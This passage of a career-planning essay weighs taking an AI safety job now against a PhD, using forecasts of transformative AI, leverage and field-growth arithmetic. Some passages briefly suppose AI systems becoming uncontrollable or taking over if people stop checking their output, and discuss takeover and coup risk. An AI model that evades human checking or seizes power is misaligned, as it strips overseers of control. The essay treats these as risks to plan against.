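The slow view relies on recent history. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years, and electricity, radio and computers did not visibly speed up that growth. Cotra leans toward faster growth. By her rough figures, growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so she sees no reason to treat 2% as a ceiling once AI and robots can do all the work of making more AI and robots.

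If the slow view is right, r could be 0.5 or higher for most of the graduate's career. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* gives an example of how this might happen. Cash machines halved the number of staff a bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open. Banks opened more, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years, falling only when smartphones let customers bank online.

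Partial automation can even push r above one. Suppose AI does 80% of the graduate's tasks at almost no cost, and she can spend all her time on the other 20%. She then produces five times as much as before. If AI takes over the last 20%, she adds nothing. The fivefold gain also assumes that five times as much of her work would be useful, which is more likely in AI safety than in tax preparation.

People could keep their jobs after transformative AI arrives and still lose much of their impact. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* lists jobs that people could keep even after AI outperforms them at all cognitive and physical labour. Some of these jobs would do real good, but a job that survives because customers prefer a human may give the worker no say in how the transition goes.

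She also has to take r and the timeline distribution from people who mean the same thing by "arrival". On a panel with Cotra, the moderator asked whether AI that could do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of about ten panellists raised their hands, and eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra questioned this, some said that AGI already more or less existed. If the graduate takes her median from forecasters like these, she should use a high r. If she combines their dates with Colbourn's r, she will reject a PhD based on two beliefs that nobody holds together.

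### The months after AI automates its own research

A third possibility is that a year's work becomes more valuable for a short time after arrival and then loses nearly all its value. Arrival here means the point when AI can do AI research without people.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates AI progress from the point when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation holds computing power constant and lets the AI improve only its software. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

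AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes faster progress. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives a 20% chance of something faster than its median. The experts in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, could not agree on whether progress would speed up or level off. CSET also warned that new data might not settle the question, because each camp would interpret it through its own assumptions. The graduate probably won't learn which r applies before she has to choose.

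Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or assess the legal risks. Those tasks are much of the work that would be left for people. Cotra thinks people must either keep checking the AI's output, which slows everything down, or stop checking and give it the power to take over.

Ajeya Cotra thinks there may be 12 months or less between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence, according to the 80,000 Hours summary of her interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026). In that time, people would have to decide how much AI labour to move from making AI smarter to making it safe and defending against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The leading companies say they plan to do this, but none has committed to a figure. If AI turned out to be good at AI research but bad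 at everything else, people would have to do much of the defensive work themselves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add decisions about legal rights for AI systems, ownership of resources in space and the sharing of power between countries. To show the pressure this would create, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. An official in the right office would face ten years' worth of decisions in one year, which is a reason to set r above one. But the official would have only a tenth of the time to think about each decision, so r should be well below ten.

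For some people, r would fall at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine-learning researchers now have influence because companies compete to hire them. These researchers could refuse to work for a company that crosses certain lines, but they would lose most of that power once AI can do their jobs.

### A worked case with three intense years

Suppose that for three years after AI arrives, each year of work is worth three ordinary ones, and that nothing she does after that matters, so r is 3 for three years and then 0. The PhD doubles her impact in ordinary years. The table shows the units she produces for different arrival dates under three assumptions about the intense years: the PhD still doubles her impact, it makes no difference, or it still doubles her impact but only people who have been in post for at least two years when AI arrives can take part.

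| AI arrives after | Job now | PhD, training still doubles impact | PhD, training makes no difference after arrival | PhD, two years in post required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 years | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 years | 14 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 years | 15 | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| 8 years | 17 | 24 | 15 | 24 |
| 10 years | 19 | 28 | 19 | 28 |

If training keeps its value and newcomers can join in, the intense years after AI arrives favor the PhD. If the student could have no impact after arrival, a PhD that doubled her impact would match the job only if AI took at least ten years to arrive. When the intense years are included, the PhD matches the job if AI takes a little over four years, because she can graduate partway through them. If the median arrival time is five years, including them lowers the break-even multiplier from 2.01 to 1.77.

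If training makes no difference after arrival, the break-even multiplier rises to 2.96. The job-holder works through all three intense years, while the student may miss some or all of them and has no advantage once she starts work.

If people need two years in post before they can have an impact, the multiplier is 2.01, the same as if the intense years didn't exist. This requirement delays both plans by two years and cancels the student's benefit from graduating just after arrival. MacAskill and Moorhouse give good reasons to expect something like it. Political terms last for years and replacing a chief executive can take months or years, so the people in charge at arrival will probably stay in charge through the most important decisions. That is a strong reason for a minister's chief adviser not to leave for a course, but a weaker reason for the graduate to take the job, since two years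 at entry level may not get her into the meetings where those decisions are made.

The length of the intense period also matters. If her training keeps its value and newcomers can join, the same nine units give a multiplier of 1.93 when spread over one year, which is close to Cotra's estimate, and 1.43 when spread over ten. A short period of important work hardly helps someone still in training, however much that work is worth, because she will probably be a student when it starts and may still be one when it ends.

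### Early arrival may also leave less time

So far, r has not depended on when AI arrives. Forethought argues that AI would probably improve more slowly if it arrived late than if it arrived early. AI can improve its own software faster than it can speed up the building of chip factories, and it will probably automate the software work first. If each improvement is also harder to find than people now expect, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. A slower pace gives institutions more warning and people longer to use AI that they can still control. They have little time to do this in Forethought's scenario for 2027, but may have a good deal in its scenario for 2045.

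For the graduate, this means a low r if AI arrives early and a higher one if it arrives late. Suppose the median is five years, and r is 0 if AI arrives within ten years and 0.4 if it takes longer. The average r is still 0.1, since there is a 25% chance that AI takes longer than ten years. The break-even multiplier is 1.61, compared with 1.56 when r is 0.1 throughout, because a late arrival leaves fewer working years for the higher r to apply. This difference is much smaller than the effect of losing the skill premium.

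A slower pace could also change which part of her career capital is worth having. Forethought notes that once AI can do a particular job, a funder could hire as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows, without spending time on recruitment. Her savings could then do more good than her skills. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* rejects the common claim that money won't matter by then. If the graduate expects AI to eliminate her skill premium, she has some reason to prefer whichever path lets her save more, which for most people isn't a PhD.

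## Why a year of work may matter more in some years than others

The calculation so far gives equal weight to every year the graduate works before transformative AI arrives. But the tenth researcher in a new field probably makes more difference than the ten-thousandth, and advice to a minister is most useful just before the minister decides. Leverage, meaning how much a given unit of work improves the outcome, can affect the graduate's choice more than halving her median timeline would.

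### When the field is growing

Todd made the case for early work in March 2023, in a comment on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Lawsen had calculated that a six-year delay might leave a career with 45% of its value. Todd agreed with many of Lawsen's points but objected that the calculation gives all work before the transition the same value. He thought the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. Work that makes the community grow would therefore be 10–20% more valuable if done a year earlier. Todd concluded that an extra year of labour now was worth 3–10 times as much as one in ten years, all else being equal.

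The arithmetic supports most of that range. A field that grows by 10% a year becomes 2.6 times as large in ten years, and one that grows by 20% becomes 6.2 times as large. To grow tenfold in that time, a field would have to grow by 26% a year. If growth slowed evenly from 40% to 10% over the decade, the field would end up nine times as large, so the top of Todd's range is plausible if the current boom fades slowly.

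If the value of a year's work is inversely proportional to the size of the field, and the field grows at a rate g per year, the weight on year t in the graduate's calculation changes from S(t) to S(t) / (1 + g)^t. The table shows the multiplier she needs from a five-year PhD.

| Field growth per year | Five-year median | Ten-year median | 20-year median | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.01 | 1.45 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
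| 10% | 3.22 | 2.28 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| 20% | 4.98 | 3.52 | 2.96 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 7.43 | 5.25 | 4.42 | 3.71 |

With a ten-year median, growth of 10% a year raises the break-even multiplier from 1.45 to about 2.3. She would need the same multiplier in a field that wasn't growing if her median were 4.2 years. The last column shows that this argument works even if transformative AI never arrives, so anyone joining a fast-growing cause has a reason to start early.

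The multipliers in the bottom rows are too high, because no field grows by 30% a year for 40 years. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations that work on non-technical AI safety, such as policy and advocacy, and estimates that this number grows by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, there would be 18 million by the time the graduate retires. The analysis also finds that a straight line fits the numbers since 2010 well, which means the field adds about the same number of people each year and its percentage growth falls. If growth stops after ten years, the multipliers for a ten-year median fall to 1.89 with 10% growth and 2.63 with 20%.

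Todd's 10–20% also applies to building the community, which the graduate wouldn't be doing in an entry-level research or policy job. He gave another reason to start direct work early, which is that some research has to happen in sequence. He thought 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. That is a good argument for starting a research programme soon, but it is less relevant to whether a particular junior person should join it now or in five years.

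Todd also thought people should act as if timelines were shorter than they believe, because the community can have more impact if AI comes soon. He suggested that if someone gives a third of her probability to AI within ten years, a third to medium timelines and a third to longer ones, the best division of people's effort might be about 70%, 15% and 15%. If effort should be proportional to probability times leverage, work aimed at short timelines would then have almost five times the leverage of work aimed at either of the others. The split is for a whole community, so some people would still spend years building career capital, but fewer people than usual.

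He thought these effects could be very large, but didn't claim to know their size. He accepted that moving a median from 25 years to 20 would change little, but thought the probability of AI within ten years could matter a lot. The table shows the same pattern. With 10% growth, cutting the median from 20 years to ten adds 0.35 to the multiplier, and cutting it from ten to five adds 0.94.

### Reasons for later work to be worth more

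In his answer the next day, Lawsen gave two reasons why leverage might rise. People who work shortly before AGI will have a much better idea of what it will look like. Experienced researchers may also become more useful as the field grows, because most of the growth has come from junior people who need direction. Todd replied that he should have mentioned that work can become more valuable closer to AGI.

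A field with ten times as many newcomers has little need for another but a great need for people who can supervise them. If the PhD would qualify the graduate to lead a team, growth in the field increases her skill premium and reduces the value of the job she could take now. But five years in that job might also qualify her to supervise, in which case growth helps her about equally on both paths.

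Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives reasons both to work early and to wait. Ord calls the main reason to wait "nearsightedness", meaning that people see a problem less clearly when it is further away. For example, someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In any of these cases, she could have achieved more by working later.

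Ord gave four considerations against this. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more from correcting its course early. Training and better organisation pay off for longer if they come early. Money and recruits can multiply, and he thought an hour spent building a movement at the start could well produce 100 hours of work later. Finally, some projects have many stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this last consideration, because examples from business suggested that it justified a head start of at most a couple of years.

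He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done early. If a year's research becomes ten times as valuable over 30 years, its value rises by about 8% a year. With a ten-year median, that rise lowers the multiplier for the PhD from 1.45 to 1.12, slightly below the figure for a world without AI.

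Ord's advice to train early and do specific research late therefore supports the PhD in two ways. But he assumed there was plenty of time. In the expert survey he used, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, and he inferred that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building the movement to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. On the shortest forecasts from 2026, the time for specialist technical work has already begun. Researchers can also now study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014.

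### The year of the work and the date of arrival

Leverage can depend on the calendar year in which the graduate works, regardless of when AI arrives. For example, a recruit who brings in other recruits has longer to do so if she starts earlier. Leverage can also depend on how soon AI arrives, regardless of the year in which she works. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made an argument of this kind in response to Ord in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*.

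Cotton-Barratt reasoned that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done before the answer is needed. The value of an extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is that total. Each person's contribution therefore counts for more if AI comes soon, because fewer other people will have had time to work on the problem. But for a given arrival date, a unit of work adds the same amount to the total whether someone does it in the first year or the last.

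Cotton-Barratt used this to compare preparing for AI within 20 years, S, with preparing for AI in the following 50, L:

value(S) / value(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

In this formula, p is the probability of each case, and n is how relevant today's work would be to it. Here r is the total work each problem would receive, not residual value. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as preparing for later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

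Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth. If extra work today attracts more people, so that a 1% boost leaves the field 1% larger permanently, later growth no longer dilutes early work. The value of an extra unit of work then depends on how much work the problem has already had, because the unit is a bigger percentage boost to a problem that has had less. The median estimate was that preparation for later AI had received three times as much work as preparation for early AI, so the ratio became 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which slightly favours later AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

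The individual estimates varied so widely that the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with the lowest inputs and 153 with the highest. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude and that people might be neglecting early AI. Forecast timelines have shortened since then, and the 0.22 in particular looks out of date. If the two periods were equally likely and the other medians still held, the ratios would be 15 and 3, both favouring preparation for early AI.

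For the graduate, the difference between the two kinds of leverage depends on her timeline distribution. Suppose she is certain that AI will arrive at the end of year ten. If the value of a year's work falls as the field grows by 10% a year, the multiplier for the PhD rises from 2 to 2.61, because the years she gives up are the most valuable. If leverage depends only on the arrival date, the multiplier stays at 2, because all her work before that date has the same leverage.

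With a constant hazard, the two kinds of discounting give the same answer, because making each later arrival date count for less has the same effect as raising the hazard. With a ten-year median, both give 2.28. Which kind someone means therefore matters less if she has a broad distribution over arrival dates than if she is confident of a date.

### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can affect most. Greenblatt believes they can affect short timelines most. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) condenses Greenblatt's reasons into two. The first is neglectedness, because on longer timelines many more people, including world leaders, will probably turn to the problem, and existing work will have more time to produce results. The second is tractability,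 because if AI comes soon, we probably already know which countries, companies, leaders and techniques will be involved and can aim our efforts at them.

Greenblatt also thinks that short timelines are riskier and that most work does more good when the risk is higher. In a simple model where effort shifts the odds of success, the second claim holds only until the risk reaches 50%, because the effect of a little extra effort is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely if AI comes soon and 60% likely if it comes late, a little extra effort has about five times as much effect in the late case. So someone very pessimistic about short timelines may have reason to prepare for longer ones, where she still sees a fair chance of success.

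Forethought considers how good the future would be if people kept control of AI, which arguments about risk usually leave out. Its January 2026 note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be ahead, governments will have made few preparations, and AI will probably improve very quickly afterwards. By the end of 2035, governments and businesses will have had years to get used to AI, but China will have a substantial chance of leading. By the end of 2045, AI will probably have been part of ordinary life for a long time, and China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

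Two researchers each estimated the value of the future in these scenarios by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group would seize power, that no other catastrophe would happen, that people with good enough values would have influence, and that those people would avoid serious mistakes as they refined their values and bargained with others. One researcher arrived at 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other at 0.044 and 0.068. Their absolute estimates differ mainly because one had a much stricter idea of good enough values. The ratios are closer, with the future worth 29% more on medium timelines than on short ones by the first researcher's estimates and 54% more by the second's.

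In these estimates, the main drawback of short timelines is a greater risk that a few people seize power while AI improves very fast, and that of long timelines is the greater influence of authoritarian governments. Forethought puts the value of the future 58–93% higher on medium timelines than on long ones. However, the first researcher's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. Correcting this would reduce the 93% to about 75%. Both researchers were unsure of their numbers and said they might have ranked short timelines first on a different day.

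Someone who could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point on 2035 timelines would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on 2027 timelines to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve this larger reduction. They should focus on short timelines, as Greenblatt also advises.

Forethought gives different advice to funders, suggesting that they focus on dates closer to 2035. On short timelines, there's little time to start organisations or train staff, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. Effective altruism has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would become about two to six times as large between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035.

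Forethought tentatively recommends that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-enabled coups, focus on timelines of ten years or more. This work is useful only if people keep control of AI, which Forethought thinks is more likely when there is longer to prepare. Of the objections to his own view, Greenblatt was most sympathetic to this one, but he doubted that such work should take a large share of people's effort and that it has more leverage on longer timelines.

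The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest, since they agree about experienced people who work on AI takeover. The graduate isn't one of them yet, and if companies automate AI research by the end of 2027, she'll have spent less than a year in an entry-level job. Her choice depends more on what she could contribute in each scenario than on what the whole field could.

In the earlier example with three plans, the two-year course narrowly beat the job, and the PhD came last. If work counts for more than 1.45 times as much when AI arrives after five years as when it arrives after ten or 20, the job becomes her best plan. If it counts for less than about 0.6 times as much, the PhD becomes her best plan. Someone working to prevent AI takeover could reasonably believe the higher ratio, and someone working on the longer-term goals could believe the lower one, even if they had the same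 timeline distribution.

### A master's degree, period by period

tlevin applies the idea to a student who could take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year than if she had gone straight into an entry-level policy job. Its benefit would end after 2036, when the rest of her CV would matter more. If she treats a median date for transformative AI at the end of 2033 as the actual date, the job offers seven years of work. The degree offers five years at 1.4 units, which also makes seven, so the two plans tie. When tlevin replaced the single date with a distribution, the degree barely won.

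The graduate needs to estimate when people will make the important decisions about AI, not just when it will arrive. Some of these decisions have probably happened already, others will come shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous, and if people avoid the worst risks, they'll still have to decide what to do with AI. tlevin therefore proposes weighting each period by the share of the important decisions that people will make in it. In a conversation with tlevin, Greenblatt endorsed weights of roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. These weights fall noticeably later than his forecasts for AI's abilities. In the graduate's model, they replace both the survival probability and the residual value, because decisions after arrival count too.

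Finally, tlevin adjusts for leverage by multiplying the value of work done before 2029 by three and work done after 2036 by a third. The table leaves out the years after 2036, when both plans produce the same amount.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Job now | Master's first | Leverage | Job, with leverage | Master's, with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
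| 2029–2032 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | **63** | | **90** | 63 |

If every year of work counts equally, the master's scores 63 and starting work immediately scores 60. Adding leverage, which gives more weight to work in some years than others, raises the score for starting immediately to 90 and leaves the master's at 63. tlevin compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it's better to arrive at once with a less powerful hose.

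The factor of three is a guess. tlevin took it from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving in 2024, and warned that the numbers might be "totally wrong". But a much smaller factor would also reverse the choice. The degree adds 40% to the 45 points after 2028, a gain of 18, but gives up the 15 points before 2029, multiplied by their leverage. The gain and the loss are equal when leverage is 18/15, or 1.2.

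With no extra leverage, the degree must boost her effectiveness by 15/45, or a third, to be worthwhile. At a leverage factor of 1.2 the boost must be 40%, and at a factor of three it must be 100%. Few two-year degrees would make her twice as effective as two more years in the job would.

The example applies the factor too widely. The arguments for the factor concern futures in which AI comes soon, but the table triples the importance of every decision before 2029, even in futures where AI takes another 15 years. If half of the 15 points come from futures with early AI, the average factor is two, and the job still wins, 75 to 63. It wins as long as more than a tenth of those points come from such futures, so the mistake probably doesn't change the answer.

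The 15 points may also overstate what the student would miss. tlevin published the example in June 2026, and some of the decisions before 2029 will have been made before her course begins. If a fifth of the 15 points fall before January 2027, she gives up 12, and the factor has to exceed 1.5 for the job to come out ahead. With a factor of three, the job is still ahead, by 81 to 63. However, the table counts each year's work only toward decisions in the same period. A report she writes in 2028 might shape a law in 2031, which would add to the value of starting early.

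She might also do some useful work as a student. At a factor of three, she would need to keep up 60% of her normal output during the course for the two plans to tie. That would be hard for a full-time student, but someone who studies in the evenings while working in a government department might manage it.

The graduate can use the same weights for a PhD from January 2027 to the end of 2031. If importance is spread evenly within each period and her skill premium lasts, she needs a multiplier of 1.51 without leverage and 2.61 with tlevin's factors. If the premium runs out after 2036, as it does for the master's, these figures rise to 2.29 and 3.43.

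tlevin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's, though after four years' leave from one, tlevin will probably not go back. A degree is at least a flexible investment, because it remains useful in many different futures if AI doesn't come before 2029. Research aimed at long timelines is riskier, since the researcher has to guess how people will be building AI by then. tlevin also thought that the AI safety field as a whole might already divide its effort in roughly the way these numbers recommend.

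### Aiming for a middle date

Todd considered leverage and skill growth together in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he described three scenarios. In the first, the leading companies are right to expect an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030. In the second, the companies have overlooked some bottlenecks, and slower growth in computing power delays the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

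A new graduate can do little in the short scenario, but her leverage is probably lower in the later ones. As a compromise, Todd recommended acting as if AI will arrive a little later than in the short scenario. He thought young people should generally focus on the medium-term scenarios. Established people who would find it harder to add much to their career capital can focus on the short one.

A person's impact is her ability to help multiplied by leverage, so it is largest when her ability is growing at the same percentage rate as leverage is falling. His claim that the best year is where the two "cross" isn't quite right, because the crossing point depends on the units and may fall in a different year. In the next table, leverage falls by 20% a year, and ability grows by 50% in the first year, then by 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

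| Year | Ability | Leverage, starting at 1 | Ability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.64 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 0.51 | **1.40** |
| 4 | 3.28 | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 3.60 | 0.33 | 1.18 |

Her impact is greatest in year three, although the leverage and ability curves meet in year 0. Starting the leverage scale at ten moves the crossing to between years four and five, but her impact is still greatest in year three. When leverage falls by 20%, ability has to grow by 25% to keep impact from falling. Her ability grows by 30% in the third year but only 20% in the fourth, so her impact starts to fall after year three.

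The calculation should also include the probability of each arrival date for transformative AI, which Todd named as the biggest consideration. If the median date is ten years away and the field grows by 10% a year, the expected value of a year's work rises only while a person's ability grows by more than about 18% a year. If the field grows by 20% a year, ability must grow by more than about 29%.

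Todd's guess that ten years of rising in government could make someone 10 or 100 times as useful implies average growth of 26% or 58% a year. Growth of 58% passes both thresholds, while 26% passes the first but falls just short of the second. In a real career, growth would probably be faster than average at first and slower later, so her best year would come before the ten years were up.

On these numbers, a mid-career official whose ability grows by 5% a year is already past her best year, which fits Todd's advice that established people should focus on the short scenario. A PhD that doubles a graduate's impact over five years raises it by 15% a year. That would be more than enough in a field that wasn't growing, but it is less than the 18% needed in a field growing by 10% a year.

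## Personal fit, failure and changing course

So far the model has calculated how much a PhD must benefit the graduate to be worth doing. Whether it would benefit her that much depends mostly on her, because people differ a great deal in how much they would gain from a PhD.

### Fit against timelines

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen argued that personal fit usually matters more than when AI arrives, because timelines don't change the value of most options much, while being well or badly suited to a particular PhD can change its value enormously. He suspected that fit matters more for a PhD than for most career choices, since a PhD can be very hard emotionally as well as intellectually. He also thought that many people shouldn't do one, however late AI comes.

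Tristan Cook, a commenter, agreed that fit is important but didn't think the post's title followed from it. He argued that if timelines get shorter, the best number of PhD students in the AI safety community probably falls, so a person needs a better fit than before to justify starting a PhD. Cook also guessed that the post would push more people towards PhDs, which he thought was the wrong direction. Lawsen replied that they probably disagreed somewhat about how far the best number had moved, but he mainly objected to the method. He didn't think it sensible to decide what share of a community should take each path and then fill the places, though he admitted he hadn't argued for this.

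But Cook's point holds without a central plan, because shorter timelines raise the threshold for each person who decides alone. How often this changes someone's choice depends on how much m varies between people.

Suppose that m follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 1.5. If fit varies widely, 80% of people have an m between 0.75 and 3. (Someone with an m below 1 would do less good as a trained researcher than in the entry-level job.) If fit varies little, 80% fall between 1.2 and about 1.9. The table gives the share of people who should do the five-year PhD.

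| Median arrival | Break-even multiplier | Share who should do the PhD, fit varies widely | Share, fit varies little |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 69% | 94% |
| 20 years | 1.27 | 62% | 83% |
| 10 years | 1.45 | 52% | 57% |
| 5 years | 2.01 | 29% | 5% |

If personal fit varies widely, a median forecast of ten years until transformative AI changes the right choice for 17 people in 100. Lawsen is right about the other 83, and Cook is right that the number who should start a PhD falls by about a quarter. A five-year median changes the right choice for 40 in 100, or for 89 in 100 if fit varies little.

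Counting people this way treats a near-tie like a serious mistake, so it also matters how much impact people lose by ignoring fit or AI timelines. If fit varies widely and the median is ten years, people who know their own fit but ignore timelines, and use the old bar of 1.14, lose 1.4% of their expected impact on average. People who ignore their fit, and all do the PhD because it is better on average, lose 11%. With a five-year median the losses are 8% and 12%, so fit still matters slightly more. If fit varies little and the median is five years, people lose 22% by ignoring timelines and less than 1% by ignoring fit.

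Lawsen's ranking therefore holds if people differ as much as he thinks and timelines aren't very short. The first condition seems likely to hold for research, though the spread used here is a guess.

The graduate should therefore test her fit before she commits five years. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* advised people who expect to be great researchers in ten years, but have never tried research, to do an internship or publish something before going to graduate school. With wide variation and a ten-year median, knowing m in advance raises expected impact from 16.7 units to 18.8, or about 13%. Delaying everything by three months lowers it by a little under 2%. A three-month internship is worthwhile even if it gives her only a fifth of the gain from knowing m, and she might also do something useful during it.

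Lawsen argued that if a path doesn't require a doctorate, people who start a PhD without checking whether they could go straight into the work are probably making a mistake, no matter when they expect transformative AI.

### How large the lead has to be

Ord guesses that when the best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it stays best about half the time, depending on how far it leads the second-best.

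Suppose the best option has a single payoff some years away, like Ord's book, and the second-best pays off immediately. On Ord's timelines, assuming a constant hazard rate between the points he gave, a payoff five years away keeps 80% of its value and one ten years away keeps about 57%. Before discounting, the best option must therefore be about 1.25 times as valuable as the second-best if its payoff is five years away, or 1.75 times if it is ten. If best options are several times better than the alternatives, as he thinks, they should remain the best choice much more than half the time.

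But Ord also accounted for neglectedness, which he thought could matter more than the chance of being too late. The table shows that growth of 10% a year in the field is enough for neglectedness to matter more.

| Time until payoff | Lead needed, Ord's distribution | With 10% field growth | Lead needed, five-year median | With 10% field growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
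| 10 years | 1.75 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 10.4 |

On Ord's timelines, someone whose best option is three times as good as the next should keep it if it pays off in five years and drop it if it takes ten. If her median timeline is five years and the field is growing, she should drop it in both cases. "About half the time" looks fair on Ord's timelines but too generous on short ones.

A lead is easy to exaggerate. The payoff of 50 that kept the first-year student at university came from *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, which says that its numbers are made up and suggests that readers try their own. It recommends betting on the future in which a person has the most leverage, which may not be the most likely one. That is good advice for someone who can explain where her 50 comes from, but someone who simply likes university can also write down 50 and get the same result in favor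 of staying.

### When the training doesn't lead to the job

The graduate has an offer for the entry-level job today. She will have to win the better job in five years' time, against whoever else wants it then. Suppose there is a chance f that no suitable job follows the PhD, and that she then takes the entry-level job after all and produces 1 unit a year. The gain she needs from the PhD is the gain she would need if the job were certain, divided by 1 − f:

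m* − 1 = (gain needed with a certain job) / (1 − f)

With a ten-year median, a 25% chance of failing and returning to entry level raises the break-even multiplier from 1.45 to 1.61, and a 50% chance raises it to 1.91. A 50% chance of failure is nearly as bad for the PhD as cutting the median from ten years to five. If she could find no useful work after failing, the multipliers would be 1.94 and 2.91 respectively.

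Finding out early reduces the damage. If she leaves for the entry-level job after two years in all of the 25% of cases that go wrong, the multiplier is 1.52 instead of 1.61.

The job can fail too, as it did for Kate, an example from 80,000 Hours, who couldn't advance any further at her non-profit. If both paths fail equally often and equally badly, the break-even multiplier doesn't change.

There is little evidence on how often people fail to get into the field. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* gives figures from MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year but the number of people who go on to do research grows only 1.25-fold. The post treats this as some evidence that employers can't fill every role with an equally good person. It could also mean that there are more applicants for each opening. If openings grow only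 as fast as the number of working researchers, each applicant's chance falls by about 31% a year, to about a sixth of its current level after five years. Applications are unlikely to grow that fast for five years, and a graduate with a doctorate would compete in a different and probably smaller pool. Even so, these figures are a reason to value an offer she already has.

Experience in other fields doesn't seem to make it easy to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, policy and law. They called the move the most complicated career transition they had made.

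Individual stories point both ways, and the graduate cannot infer her own odds from either of the two here. Ziegler needed only six weeks of study. Another person quit a job in 2017, studied machine learning for about a year, roughly following a plan that Dario Amodei had described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and applied to OpenAI and other organisations. That person received no offers and was burned out by the end of the year.

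### Searching in mid-career

A model posted on the EA Forum in 2025 makes failure central to its calculation. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months unpaid while she applies for AI safety jobs.

Offers arrive at random, at an average rate of s a year, which is the number of jobs she applies for in a year multiplied by her chance of getting each one. While she searches, she loses c a year in pay, donations and progress in her old career. She takes the first offer she gets, which ends the search, and then gains g a year compared with her old job, counting both her impact and any change in pay. She discounts the future at a rate ρ, which can represent the hazard of transformative AI.

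A gain of g a year that goes on indefinitely is worth g/ρ on the day it starts. In a short time dt, the chance of an offer is s × dt, so searching for that long brings an expected benefit of s × dt × g/ρ and costs c × dt. Searching is worthwhile if the benefit is larger, which means

s × g / ρ > c

The value of the whole search is the difference between the two sides multiplied by its expected discounted length:

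value = (s × g/ρ − c) × (1 − e^(−(s + ρ) × ℓ)) / (s + ρ)

Here ℓ is the longest she is prepared to search. The second factor is always positive, so on these assumptions a longer search makes a good gamble better and a bad one worse, but never turns one into the other.

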